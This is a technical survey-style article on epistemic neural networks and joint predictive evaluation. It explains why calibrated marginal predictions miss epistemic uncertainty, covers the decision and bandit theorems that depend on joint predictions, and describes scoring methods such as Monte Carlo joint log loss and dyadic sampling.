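# Epistemic neural networks and joint predictive evaluation of large models

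## What single predictions leave out

The output of an epistemic neural network depends on a random draw as well as on its input. Each draw gives somewhat different predictions, and averaging over many draws gives a probability for every combination of labels that several inputs might have. Osband, Wen and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the design in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021). They argued that an ordinary classifier's probabilities can be right on average without showing whether more data would change them.

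Given one input, a network that sorts images or answers yes-or-no questions assigns a probability to each possible label. This is a *marginal prediction*. A *joint prediction* assigns a probability to every combination of labels for several inputs. The number of inputs is its *order*, written τ, so a marginal prediction has τ = 1. A joint prediction for ten yes-or-no questions contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities.

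The usual score for a probabilistic prediction is *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 on the right label gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.01 gives 4.61. As Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, forecasters minimise their expected log loss by reporting the probabilities they actually hold. The same formula applies to a joint prediction, using the probability that the model gave to the whole combination of labels that occurred.

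*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) gives the standard test, which sorts inputs into bins by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of inputs that turned out positive. In the bin around 70%, about 70% should be positive. The expected calibration error is the average gap across bins, weighted by the number of inputs in each.

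Large language models do well by this standard, at least before fine-tuning. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), base models are well calibrated even on the meaning of whole answers, though they are trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) recalibrated the next-token probabilities of 45 public model checkpoints and improved log loss by less than 0.34%. But calibration alone does not make predictions informative. The same paper gives the example of a predictor that ignores the preceding text and always outputs the overall frequency of each token, which is perfectly calibrated.

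Calibration does not show where uncertainty comes from. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity and would remain even with more data, while *epistemic* uncertainty comes from not having learned enough and would be removed by more data or knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives the example of a program learning an unfamiliar arcade game. The program's uncertainty about how the game works is epistemic. If the game turns out to be Tetris, its uncertainty about the random shape of the next piece is aleatoric and remains however long it plays.

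The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the definitions suggest. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating both kinds together, acknowledges that an extra measurement on each input can shrink even the aleatoric part, because it changes the prediction problem. Bickford Smith and colleagues also complain, with some justification, that researchers have used these two words for half a dozen distinct mathematical quantities. Joint predictions avoid part of that dispute because they are probabilities of observable events.

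### A thousand answers at 50%

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 50% on each of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A fresh coin toss might decide the answer each time someone asks a question, or the answers might be fixed, half of them yes and half no, when the model has no information about which are which.

In both worlds, the calibration plot is a single point at a prediction of 50% and a frequency of about 50%, so the expected calibration error is close to zero. The log loss is also the same, 0.69 per question, because a prediction of 50% gives the same loss whichever answer comes up. No metric computed from one answer per question can distinguish the worlds, even though there are 1,000 facts to learn in the second and none in the first.

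If every question is asked twice, about 500 of the 1,000 pairs of answers agree in the coin-toss world, and all 1,000 agree in the settled world. The correct joint prediction is therefore 0.25 for each of the four combinations in the coin-toss world, and 0.5 each for yes-yes and no-no in the settled world. A model that uses the coin-toss prediction in the settled world has a joint log loss of 1.39 per pair, compared with 0.69 for the correct prediction.

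A joint prediction can distinguish the two worlds only if the inputs are the same, or similar enough that learning one label helps predict the other. For two unrelated questions, the joint prediction would be 0.25 on each combination of labels in both worlds.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument with X-rays. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. The scans that receive this prediction may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which. With one diagnosis per scan, the data look the same in both cases. A second doctor's independent reading of each scan would distinguish them, because the two doctors would disagree half the time on ambiguous scans and never on clear ones. But a second reading is not always possible.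 A patient's health outcome, for example, happens only once, and Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot overcome this limitation.

Trained networks show the gap too. In *The Neural Testbed* (2021), Osband, Wen and colleagues compared seven methods on artificial classification problems. The methods were nearly indistinguishable on the usual measures, with accuracy between 79.0% and 79.6% and expected calibration error between 0.078 and 0.085. The researchers then scored joint predictions over ten inputs by how much their log loss exceeded that of a predictor with full knowledge of the process that generated the data. The excess ranged from 0.95 for the best method to 1.38 for the worst. These results show that good calibration does not guarantee good joint predictions, though the ranking of methods on these small synthetic problems may not carry over to large networks.

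### Two agents and one coin

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives the simplest worked example, in which two agents (programs that learn and predict) face a coin that may be biased. The first agent models the tosses as independent, each with a chance of heads of exactly 2/3. The second models the coin as always landing the same way, with probability 2/3 that it is always heads and 1/3 that it is always tails.

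Both agents give tails a probability of 1/3 on a single toss, so both incur a log loss of 1.10 if tails comes up. One-toss tests cannot distinguish the agents, however many are run, if each test uses a new coin.

The agents' predictions differ for two tosses. The first agent gives two tails a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, while the second gives it 1/3, because if the first toss is tails, the coin is tails-only and the next toss must be tails as well. The first agent's probability for τ tails in a row is (1/3)^τ, while the second's stays at 1/3 for any τ. For ten tails, the probabilities are about 0.000017 and 0.33, which differ by a factor of nearly 20,000. If ten tails occur, the joint log loss is 10.99 for the first agent and 1.10 for the second.

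The second agent is not necessarily better. Suppose a coin shows seven heads and three tails in some particular order. The first agent gave that sequence a probability of about 0.002, roughly twice what a uniform guess over the 1,024 possible sequences would give. The second gave it zero, so its log loss is infinite. Which agent is right depends on the coins they actually face. Wen and colleagues argue only that finding out requires testing predictions on several tosses together rather than one at a time.

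### Rabbit, duck, and what one label would teach

A joint prediction holds something further, a forecast of learning. Osband and colleagues show this with a network that predicts whether a randomly chosen person would call a certain drawing a rabbit or a duck. The network gives each label 0.5. Imagine asking two people about the same drawing. Two quite different joint predictions fit that one marginal prediction:

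| First person, second person | Ambiguous drawing | Too little training data |
|---|---|---|
| rabbit, rabbit | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| rabbit, duck | 0.25 | 0 |
| duck, rabbit | 0.25 | 0 |
| duck, duck | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Bayes' rule turns either column into a prediction for the second label once the first is known:

P(second is rabbit | first is rabbit) = P(rabbit, rabbit) / P(first is rabbit).

For the ambiguous drawing this is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. One person's answer doesn't change the prediction, so more labels would not help. With too little training data it is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, and a single label would settle the question. Most real cases fall in between. For example, if the two matching combinations had probability 0.4 each and the two mixed ones 0.1 each, one "rabbit" label would raise the prediction from 0.5 to 0.8.

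An ordinary network cannot express the right-hand column. To get a joint prediction from it, one has to multiply its marginal predictions, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in every cell. This treats all doubt as ambiguity, whatever its actual source.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) arrived at the same tables by a different method in *Experts Don't Cheat*. They train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question and give it one answer when it predicts the other. If the model already has the right probabilities, the extra answer doesn't improve its prediction, so any improvement measures what the model has not learned. The measure is the joint probability of seeing a label twice minus the square of its marginal probability. That gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the ambiguous drawing and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the other. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model is calibrated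 on pairs, this difference equals the variance of the true probability around the model's estimate, among inputs the model does not distinguish. In the right-hand column the true probability is either 0 or 1, so its variance around 0.5 is 0.25.

The table describes how an ideal Bayesian learner would update, so a network that takes a few training steps on one new label may change its predictions by more or less than the table implies. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) also concludes that "reducible by more data" is a poor definition of epistemic uncertainty unless it specifies which data. Young's example has two kinds of input, A and B. All the training data are of kind A, where labels are fair coin tosses. All B-inputs share the same label, which was set by a single hidden coin toss. No amount of A-data helps predict a B-label, but one B-label reveals all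 the others. Joint predictions handle this case rather well, because they show that a B-label would help predict another B-label and an A-label would not. The right-hand column of the table gives the correct joint prediction for two B-inputs, and the left-hand column gives it for an A-input and a B-input.

### Ensembles, their cost, and the DeepMind programme

Methods for producing such tables existed before 2021. A *Bayesian neural network* replaces the single trained set of weights with a probability distribution over sets of weights that fit the data. Computing that distribution properly is infeasible for large networks, so a *deep ensemble* approximates it with several networks, called *particles*, trained separately from different random starting points. The joint prediction is the product of the marginal predictions within each particle, averaged over the particles. If one particle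 assigns probability 1 to rabbit and another assigns probability 1 to duck, the average is the right-hand column of the table. If both assign 0.5 to each label, the average is the left-hand column.

DeepMind's Efficient Agent Team in Mountain View, California, whose central figures included Ian Osband, Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy, made joint predictions into a research programme. The team was interested in agents that gather their own data. In *active learning*, for example, an algorithm picks the examples that people should label next, so that each label teaches it as much as possible. In *Thompson sampling*, an agent draws one plausible model of the world at random, takes the action that is best under it, and draws again later. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, a precursor from the same group, describes a game-playing agent that does roughly this with an ensemble, picking one particle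 at random and following it for a stretch of play. Both techniques go wrong if the algorithm treats randomness, such as the result of a coin toss, as something more data could resolve. In July 2021 Wen and colleagues proved that making several kinds of decisions well requires good joint predictions.

Computation then became the obstacle, because an ensemble of a hundred particles takes a hundred times as much of it as a single network, both in training and for every prediction. Adding particles improves joint predictions, but according to Osband and colleagues, practical ensembles often stop at ten or fewer. For a network that costs millions to train once, training even ten is unrealistic.

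One way to save compute when building an ensemble is to train one network most of the way and let copies diverge near the end. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how this affects disagreement among small language models. By their fitted curve, copies that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the disagreement that fully independent networks would have, and copies that share the first 90% lose about 82%. Training only small add-on modules, known as LoRA adapters, on top of a late shared checkpoint cut the disagreement by a further factor of two to four. Because an ensemble's value comes from disagreement among its members, these methods lose much of that value.

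The team's own solution was the *epinet*, a small network that attaches to a large, already trained one and takes the random draw as an extra input. Every draw uses the same large network, so the variation comes from a fixed random component rather than from separate training runs. By 2024 the team was applying epistemic neural networks to language models. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used one with a form of Thompson sampling to choose which pairs of answers to submit for comparison, with a simulator in place of human raters. The team, now part of Google DeepMind, built further on the idea in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, March 2026).

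## Why good decisions need joint predictions

Suppose a film service recommends two films to a new user and succeeds if the user enjoys at least one. Wen and colleagues use this problem to show how correct single predictions can lead to a poor choice. There are two equally common types of user, and the service does not know which type it faces. The chances that each film pleases each type, rounded to two decimals, are:

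| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User of type A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| User of type B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Unknown user | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The marginal predictions in the bottom row are exactly right. A service that picks the two highest recommends films 3 and 4. Whatever their type, a user has a 27% chance of disliking one of these and a 50% chance of disliking the other, so about 13% of users dislike both. Films 1 and 2 have lower scores, but fewer than 1 in 20,000 users dislike both.

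Once the type is known, a user's reactions to the films are independent. They are correlated only because the service does not know the type. For example, a user who dislikes film 1 will almost certainly like film 2. A service that multiplies its marginal predictions ignores this correlation. It estimates a failure rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% for films 1 and 2 and about 15% for films 3 and 4, so it still prefers films 3 and 4, which are the worse pair.

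Labels can also depend on each other for reasons that more data would not remove. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), a review of programs that forecast how people move through a shared space, warns that separately predicted paths can contradict the joint distribution when combined. Two people approaching a narrow door may each have a 50% chance of going first, but they cannot both go first. Most early systems predicted each person separately, which takes less computation. SocialGAN was an exception. It used a single random draw to predict the paths of everyone in the scene, much as an epistemic neural network uses one draw for a whole batch of inputs. Good joint predictions are therefore useful for more than expressing ignorance, though the theory below is about ignorance.

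### Decisions that need only marginal predictions

Whether the service needs joint predictions depends on its goal. If the goal is for users to enjoy as many films as possible, rather than at least one, films 3 and 4 are the right choice, because the expected number of films enjoyed is 1.23, compared with 1.00 for films 1 and 2. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, however strongly the parts depend on each other. Marginal predictions are therefore enough whenever the total reward is the sum of separate rewards for each input, as when a program sorts photographs and every mistake counts equally.

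Even then, calibrated predictions may not lead to the best decisions. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) notes that if predictions are calibrated, acting as though they were correct earns at least as much as any other rule based on those predictions alone. But a rule that uses more information about each input might earn more.

In *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference*, Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022) make a similar distinction for learning. Marginal log loss is the right measure for a model that developers train once and don't update, while joint log loss suits a model that keeps learning from new labels. This seems a fair correction to the broader claim that joint predictions are what matters, since many classifiers in use stay fixed after training.

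### A decision no better than a guess

Osband and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that for any batch size τ there is a decision problem in which perfect marginal predictions lead to choices no better than random ones. The proof constructs the problem explicitly.

Each label y is +1 or −1. All τ labels in the batch are equal, and the shared value is +1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each. An action is a list of τ numbers a₁, …, a_τ, each also +1 or −1, so there are 2^τ possible actions. The reward is

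1 − ((a₁y₁ + … + a_τy_τ) / τ)².

With two labels, the actions (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) earn 0, while (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) earn 1, whichever value the labels share. With more labels, any action that is half +1 and half −1 earns the full reward of 1 for certain. (For odd τ the construction needs a small adjustment.)

An agent that knows the marginal probabilities and multiplies them treats the labels as independent coin tosses. For independent tosses, the squared average in the formula has an expected value of 1/τ whatever the action. Every action therefore appears to be worth 1 − 1/τ, so the agent picks one at random. A random action does earn 1 − 1/τ on average, so the agent correctly predicts its own average result, but it cannot tell that some actions are better than others.

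The shortfall is 1/τ, which is 0.5 for two labels, 0.1 for ten and 0.01 for a hundred. In large batches the agent does no better than guessing, but guessing is nearly optimal there, so the theorem is weaker than it seems.

The gap is small because of the particular reward, and a different reward can make it much larger. In an example where ten labels still always match, the agent can take either a certain payment of 0.01 or a bet that pays 1 if all ten match. Multiplying the marginals gives a match a probability of 2/1,024, or about 0.002, so the agent takes the certain payment. It earns 0.99 less than the bet would have paid, and far less than it would earn on average by tossing a coin to choose.

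### What an accurate joint prediction guarantees

The positive result appears as Proposition 2.1 in the paper by Wen and colleagues and as Theorem 2 in the one by Osband and colleagues. It compares the agent's joint prediction with the ideal one, meaning the prediction that perfect Bayesian reasoning would draw from the same training data. The measure is the *KL divergence*, the expected extra joint log loss from using the agent's prediction in place of the ideal one. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the action and the labels in the batch. If the agent takes the action that looks best under its own joint prediction, then

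loss in expected reward ≤ √(2 × KL divergence).

The argument is short. By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions with a KL divergence of d give any event probabilities that differ by at most √(d/2), and expected rewards between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than that either. The agent can therefore overrate the action it chose by at most √(d/2) and underrate the best action by at most the same amount. Together the two errors come to √(2d). (The proof that Wen and colleagues print counts only one of these errors but allows it twice the size, so the result stands.)

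The guarantee covers every such reward function at once, but it requires very accurate predictions. It ensures a loss below 0.1 only if the divergence is under 0.005 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), and a loss below 0.01 only if the divergence is under 0.00005 nats. These limits apply to the whole batch, so with ten inputs the first allows an average of 0.0005 nats per input. Above 0.5 nats, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative, because no decision can lose more than 1.

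Trained networks can be far from this. In the *Neural Testbed* comparison, the worst method's joint log loss was 0.43 above the best method's. That method's divergence from the ideal was therefore at least 0.43 on average, so the formula could guarantee, at best, a loss of no more than 0.93.

Actual losses may be much smaller than the bound. For the ten matching labels, multiplying the marginals gives a divergence of 9 × ln 2, or 6.24 nats, and a bound of 3.5. The agent loses 0.1 in the problem from Theorem 1 and 0.99 with the bet. The bound has to allow for the bet because it holds for every reward function.

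Researchers also cannot check the condition on real data, because they cannot compute the ideal prediction for a realistic problem. They can measure the joint log loss on test data. This loss differs from the KL divergence by the same amount for every model, so both rank models in the same order. A test can therefore show which of two models has the better guarantee, but not how strong either guarantee is.

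The bound also clarifies Theorem 1. In the main text, Osband and colleagues describe the failing network as having a small marginal log loss, but in the proof its loss is 0.69 per label. That is the lowest possible loss for those labels, but no better than guessing 50% every time. A marginal loss close to zero would rule out such failures in small batches. When an agent multiplies its marginals, its joint log loss is the sum of its marginal losses, and the KL divergence cannot exceed that sum. Two labels with an expected loss of 0.001 each give a divergence of at most 0.002, so the agent's decision is at most 0.06 worse than the best one. Multiplying marginals does serious harm only when the predictions for some labels are uncertain, or when the batch is so large that many small losses add up.

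### Learning one label at a time

So far the agent has made only one decision. Wen and colleagues next consider an agent that receives labelled examples one at a time and cannot go back to old ones. After each example, it computes new parameters from its current parameters and that example alone, as networks do in ordinary training. It is scored only on how well it predicts the next label, which is a marginal prediction.

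Their Theorem 4.1 shows that the agent still needs joint information. If the total expected KL divergence of its next-label predictions from time t to the end is ε nats, then its parameters at time t must retain all but at most ε nats of the information in the past data about the joint distribution of the remaining labels.

Suppose an agent starts out considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely. It should estimate a 60% probability of heads after seeing either two heads in three tosses or 299 heads in 498. One more head should raise the estimate to 67% in the first case but only to 60.1% in the second. An agent that stored only the 60% estimate could not determine how much to change it. If it also stored the number of tosses, it could update correctly and make joint predictions. For example, the probability that the next two tosses are both heads is 0.40 after three tosses and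 0.36 after 498.

The theorem is about what the parameters contain, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could satisfy its condition by storing all its data. A network that meets the condition need not be able to output a joint prediction directly. The agent can still build one slowly by predicting a label, learning from it as if it were real, and then predicting the next. The chain rule of probability ensures that a joint prediction built this way is as accurate as the agent's step-by-step predictions. Later work on bandits, discussed below, relies on essentially this procedure.

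Kirsch and colleagues use the chain rule in the opposite direction. A model with good joint predictions could take in new labels without retraining by conditioning on them, as in the rabbit-and-duck table, where one answer gives a prediction for the next. They tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with *MC dropout*, which gets varied predictions from one network by switching off random parts of it. They drew 10,000 variants of the network and conditioned on five new labels.

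The attempt failed. When the new examples were especially informative, conditioning on them left accuracy 5.7 percentage points below that of a network that ignored them, while ordinary retraining raised accuracy by 2.0 points. With randomly chosen examples, conditioning made no difference and retraining added 1.8 points. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that random sampling works poorly with so many parameters. Their experiment covers one approximation on one small dataset, so it does not count against the theory, but it shows that a method can produce joint predictions too poor to learn from.

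### The arm worth trying

Joint predictions matter more when an agent's choices determine what it observes. The standard model of this is the *multi-armed bandit*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among K actions, called arms, and observes only the reward of the arm it chose. It has to balance using the arm that looks best now against trying others that might be better.

In Wen and colleagues' example, K − 1 of the arms give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability at every pull, and the agent knows this. The remaining arm always gives the same reward, which the agent considers equally likely to be 1 or 0. The marginal prediction for every arm is therefore 0.5.

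The best plan is to pull the unknown arm first. If the reward is 1, the agent keeps pulling that arm. If it is 0, the agent switches to any other arm, having given up an average reward of 0.5. Over 1,000 rounds, this plan yields an average total reward of about 750, compared with 500 for pulling only the coin-toss arms. The agent can find this plan from a joint prediction of just two pulls of each arm, because only the unknown arm is certain to give the same reward both times.

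An agent that sees only marginal predictions has no reason to prefer that arm. If it breaks ties at random, it needs about K rounds to find the informative arm and loses (K − 1)/4 in expected reward through the delay. The loss is only 2.25 with ten arms but about 250 with a thousand. If the agent always breaks ties in favour of the same coin-toss arm, it never finds the informative one. The loss from the missing information therefore depends heavily on the number of arms and on luck.

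*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the point to continuous rewards. Suppose the next reward from either of two arms has a variance of 5. For arm A, 4 of this comes from noise and 1 from not knowing the arm's true average. For arm B, the split is reversed. Predictions of a single reward are equally spread out for both arms, though there is far more to learn from arm B. If a model simulates a long run of rewards from each arm and averages them, the noise cancels out. Over many such runs, the averages have a variance of about 1 for arm A and about 4 for arm B.

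### How far ahead must an agent predict?

The most ambitious result from Wen and colleagues, Theorem 5.1, bounds an agent's *regret*, the expected reward it loses compared with always pulling the best arm. The rewards are 0 or 1, and the arms may depend on each other, so that pulling one can teach the agent about another. The agent uses an approximate form of Thompson sampling. In each round it:

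1. simulates τ rounds of rewards for all K arms from its joint prediction;
2. treats the simulated rewards as real data and draws a set of average rewards, one per arm, that is plausible in light of them;
3. pulls the arm with the highest drawn average and learns from the real reward.

Suppose that in every round the expected KL divergence between the agent's joint prediction and the ideal one is at most ε. Then over T rounds

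regret ≤ √(½ K T ln K) + T × K/√(2τ) + T × √(2ε).

The square-root term is the known bound for exact Thompson sampling. It grows more slowly than T, so its average per round shrinks towards zero. The term with τ arises because a finite simulation cannot fully identify the best arm, and the term with ε arises because predictions are inaccurate. Both grow in proportion to T.

For 10 arms, 10,000 rounds, τ = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the three terms are about 339, 2,236 and 1,414. They add up to a bound of about 3,990, which is 40% of the most an agent could lose (10,000). The bound is this high even though ε = 0.01 is a severe requirement, since it applies to the joint prediction of 10,000 rewards (1,000 for each arm) and must hold in every round.

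Unless τ exceeds K²/2, the term with τ is at least T by itself, which makes the bound uninformative. Exceeding K²/2 requires simulating more than 50 rounds for 10 arms, 5,000 for 100 and 500,000 for 1,000. Wen and colleagues say that predicting on the order of K steps ahead is sufficient for efficient exploration, but they set τ at K/ε or more. With τ = K/ε, the term stays below T only if ε is less than 2/K, so the horizon needed still grows with the square of the number of arms.

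Part of this demand comes from the proof, which adds up the estimation errors of all K arms, although only the largest can mislead the agent. A standard inequality for the largest of K errors would replace the term with T × √(2 ln K / τ), which is 679 in the example rather than 2,236. This new term falls below T once τ exceeds 2 ln K, which is about 5 for ten arms. The prediction-error term would not change.

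Other evidence suggests that low orders can be useful. Two pulls are enough in the bandit with one unknown arm. Ahdritz and colleagues find that even a few independent labels per input can meaningfully separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Higher orders quickly require much more data, because the amount their method needs grows with the number of possible label combinations, which for ten classes is 100 with two labels and 1,000 with three.

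### Later results on bandits

Wen and colleagues conjectured that a similar bound would hold for a simpler algorithm, in which the agent averages each arm's simulated rewards instead of drawing plausible averages in the second step. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024) prove a bound for a closely related algorithm in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*. They represent the problem as a table with a row for each arm and a column for each round, in which the agent has seen only the rewards it collected. A sequence model, trained beforehand on similar tasks, fills in the missing entries one at a time, predicting each from the real and simulated rewards already in its row. The agent pulls the arm whose row has the highest average, then discards the simulated entries and repeats the process.

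Let Δ be the model's excess log loss on the full sequence of T rewards from one arm, compared with a model that knows the true distribution. In terms of total regret, the bound is

regret ≤ √(½ K T ln K) + T × √(KΔ/2).

The bound has no separate term for the length of the simulation. With 10 arms, 10,000 rounds and Δ = 0.001 per arm (0.01 across all ten), its terms are 339 and 707, for a total of 1,046. This is only roughly comparable with 3,990, because Δ here covers 10,000 rewards per arm rather than 1,000 and the two theorems make different assumptions.

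Cai and colleagues also criticise the earlier theorem because it applies only to rewards of 0 or 1 and requires accurate predictions given whatever history the agent's own choices have produced. A low loss on held-out data does not appear to ensure such accuracy. Their own bound depends only on a loss of this kind. The key step in the proof is that the divergence between the true table and the model's table equals K × Δ regardless of the order in which an agent uncovers the entries, so the agent cannot compound the model's errors by choosing which entries to uncover.

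This is an improvement because developers can train for low Δ directly, but the assumptions are stronger in other respects. The arms must be independent, which excludes cases like the film recommender, where a reaction to one film reveals a lot about another. The training tasks must come from the same population as the new ones, and the order of an arm's rewards must carry no information. This last condition applies to the real rewards and not to the model, which helps because Mittal and colleagues prove that several transformer designs meant to make predictions independent of order do not guarantee it. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) extends the regret analysis to problems in which new information arrives before each choice.

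Both regret bounds contain a term that grows in proportion to T, and Cai and colleagues show that a better proof cannot remove it in general. An agent that wrongly dismisses an arm at the start never pulls it, so it never collects the data that would correct the mistake. In a case they construct, a slightly wrong initial belief adds a constant amount of regret per round, even over a long horizon. Accurate joint predictions before the first pull therefore matter more for such an agent than for a learner whose data don't depend on its actions.

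The way the model generates rewards also affects how much the agent explores. If the agent simulates just one reward per arm and pulls the arm with the highest, noise drives its choices and it never stops exploring. If it averages many draws of the next reward, each made without regard to the others, it gets the arm's current expected reward and barely explores. The average reflects what the agent has yet to learn about the arm only when each simulated reward depends on the ones before it. Simulating every remaining round takes a lot of computation, but in a news recommendation task with ten articles, Cai and colleagues found that 500 simulated rewards per article worked about as well.

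## How joint predictions are scored

The *joint log loss of order τ* is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the τ labels that occurred together. An epistemic neural network produces this probability by averaging over its random input, the *epistemic index* z:

P̂(y₁, …, y_τ) = average over z of [p(y₁ | x₁, z) × … × p(y_τ | x_τ, z)].

Computing this average exactly is rarely possible, because z can usually take infinitely many values. In the *Neural Testbed*, Osband and colleagues use a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning one based on random samples:

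1. Draw M values of the index.
2. For each value, multiply the probabilities that the network gives to the τ correct labels.
3. Average the M products and take the negative logarithm.

The logarithm has to come after the average. Otherwise, the score would depend only on the predictions for each input separately and would not reflect any connection between them.

Kirsch and colleagues point out that the joint log loss also equals the total loss from predicting the labels one at a time and updating on each before predicting the next. Suppose a batch contains the same image ten times, always with the same label. Half of the index values give that label a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. The first label gets a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Updating on it gives more weight to the index values that gave it 0.9, so the second label gets 0.82, the third 0.89 and the rest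 about 0.90 each. The ten losses add up to 1.75. A network that gave each label 0.5 independently would have a total loss of 6.93.

### Too few draws overstate the loss

With a single draw of the index, the network in this example gives the ten labels a probability of either 0.35 or one in ten billion. The loss is then 1.05 or 23.03, which averages 12.04, far above the correct 1.75. With ten draws the expected estimate is 1.83, and with a thousand it is within 0.001 of the correct value. The estimate is too high on average because the logarithm is curved, so underestimating a probability raises the loss by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Marginal loss has the same bias, but it is smaller. In this example, one draw gives an average of 1.20 instead of 0.69.

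On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Osband and colleagues used 1,000 draws for their main results and tried numbers from 10 to 3,000. The joint log loss was still falling beyond 1,000 draws, so their published losses for epinets are slightly too high. An ensemble has no such error, because one can average over all its particles, so the comparison is biased against the epinet. But an average over 1,000 draws is itself a valid joint prediction, and its loss is the relevant one for anyone who would use only 1,000 draws in practice.

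Larger batches need many more draws. Each product takes only τ multiplications, but as τ grows, fewer index values give a reasonable probability to all the labels at once, and the estimate depends on sampling those values.

### Why random batches are uninformative

Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020), in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, tested joint predictions in the obvious way, by scoring randomly chosen test inputs together in batches of five. They scored seven methods for regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a label. They rejected this approach because the joint scores depended almost entirely on the marginal ones and so added little information.

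Their two reasons are that differences in marginal quality outweigh everything else and that the inputs in a random batch are almost uncorrelated. A weak correlation has little effect on the score. If two quantities follow a Gaussian distribution with a correlation of 0.1, modeling the correlation instead of ignoring it improves the expected joint log loss by only 0.005 nats. With a correlation of 0.9, the improvement is 0.83 nats. Kirsch and colleagues add that curated datasets are usually as diverse as possible, which makes random batches even less correlated.

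*Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen et al., 2022) illustrates the problem using a bag of M coins. Each coin has its own unknown probability of heads, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and every toss uses a coin picked at random from the bag. One agent assigns heads a 50% probability on every toss and treats all tosses as independent. Its marginal predictions are perfect, but it never learns that a particular coin favours heads.

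By their Proposition 1, this agent's expected loss exceeds the ideal agent's by at most an amount of order τ³/M. The two agents make different predictions only if some coin appears twice in a batch, which has a probability of about τ²/(2M), and the difference in their average loss is then at most τ × ln 2. With a million coins and ten tosses, a repeat happens about once in 22,000 batches, and the expected difference is at most 0.0003 nats, too small for any realistic test to detect.

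When inputs have many dimensions, two random inputs are rarely close enough for one label to help predict the other. The problem is smaller with few dimensions. In the original *Neural Testbed*, inputs had two dimensions, and random batches of ten were enough to distinguish methods whose marginal scores were nearly identical. The objection from Wang and colleagues is therefore strongest for high-dimensional data, which includes most data of practical interest.

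Osband and colleagues next tried logistic regression, in which a random flat boundary through the origin separates the two labels almost without noise. They compared an ideal agent, which averages over all possible boundaries, with an uninformed agent, which gives each label a probability of 50%. With five or more dimensions, the ideal agent's loss was still more than half the uninformed agent's, even at τ = 10,000.

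This failure probably comes more from the Monte Carlo estimate than from the labels. In five dimensions, a flat boundary through the origin can divide 10,000 points in at most about 8 × 10¹⁴ ways. If the labels have no noise, the ideal agent's expected loss is at most the logarithm of that number, or 34 nats, while the uninformed agent's is 6,931 nats. With only 100 points, the ideal agent's expected loss is at most 16 nats and the uninformed agent's is 69. By the same counting argument, ten points per dimension are always enough to make the uninformed agent's expected loss at least twice the ideal agent's.

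But the researchers estimated the ideal agent's loss from 10,000 random boundaries, hardly any of which would come close to reproducing thousands of labels, so the estimate was much too high. In this problem the batch size needed grows only in proportion to the dimension, but the number of draws needed becomes unmanageable. Either way, scoring random batches is impractical.

### Dyadic sampling

The solution that Osband and colleagues propose is to build batches in which inputs repeat. *Dyadic sampling* works as follows:

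1. Draw two test inputs at random. These are the *anchors*.
2. Fill a batch of ten places by choosing one of the two anchors at random for each place.
3. Give each place a label. With synthetic data, this is a fresh draw from the true probabilities for that anchor. With real data, it is the anchor's one recorded label every time.
4. Compute the joint log loss of the batch, and average the result over many batches.

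On ImageNet, the researchers split the test images into pairs, so that each image serves as an anchor once.

On average, 511 of every 512 batches contain both anchors. In the logistic regression problem with many dimensions, the labels of two random anchors are almost independent, so an ideal agent has two unknown labels to guess and loses about 1.39 nats. The uninformed agent treats the batch as ten unknown labels and loses 6.93 nats. The loss is also easy to estimate, because a noise-free batch has only four plausible combinations of labels and about a quarter of the draws match the correct one. In the experiment, dyadic sampling with τ = 10 separated the agents at every dimension tested.

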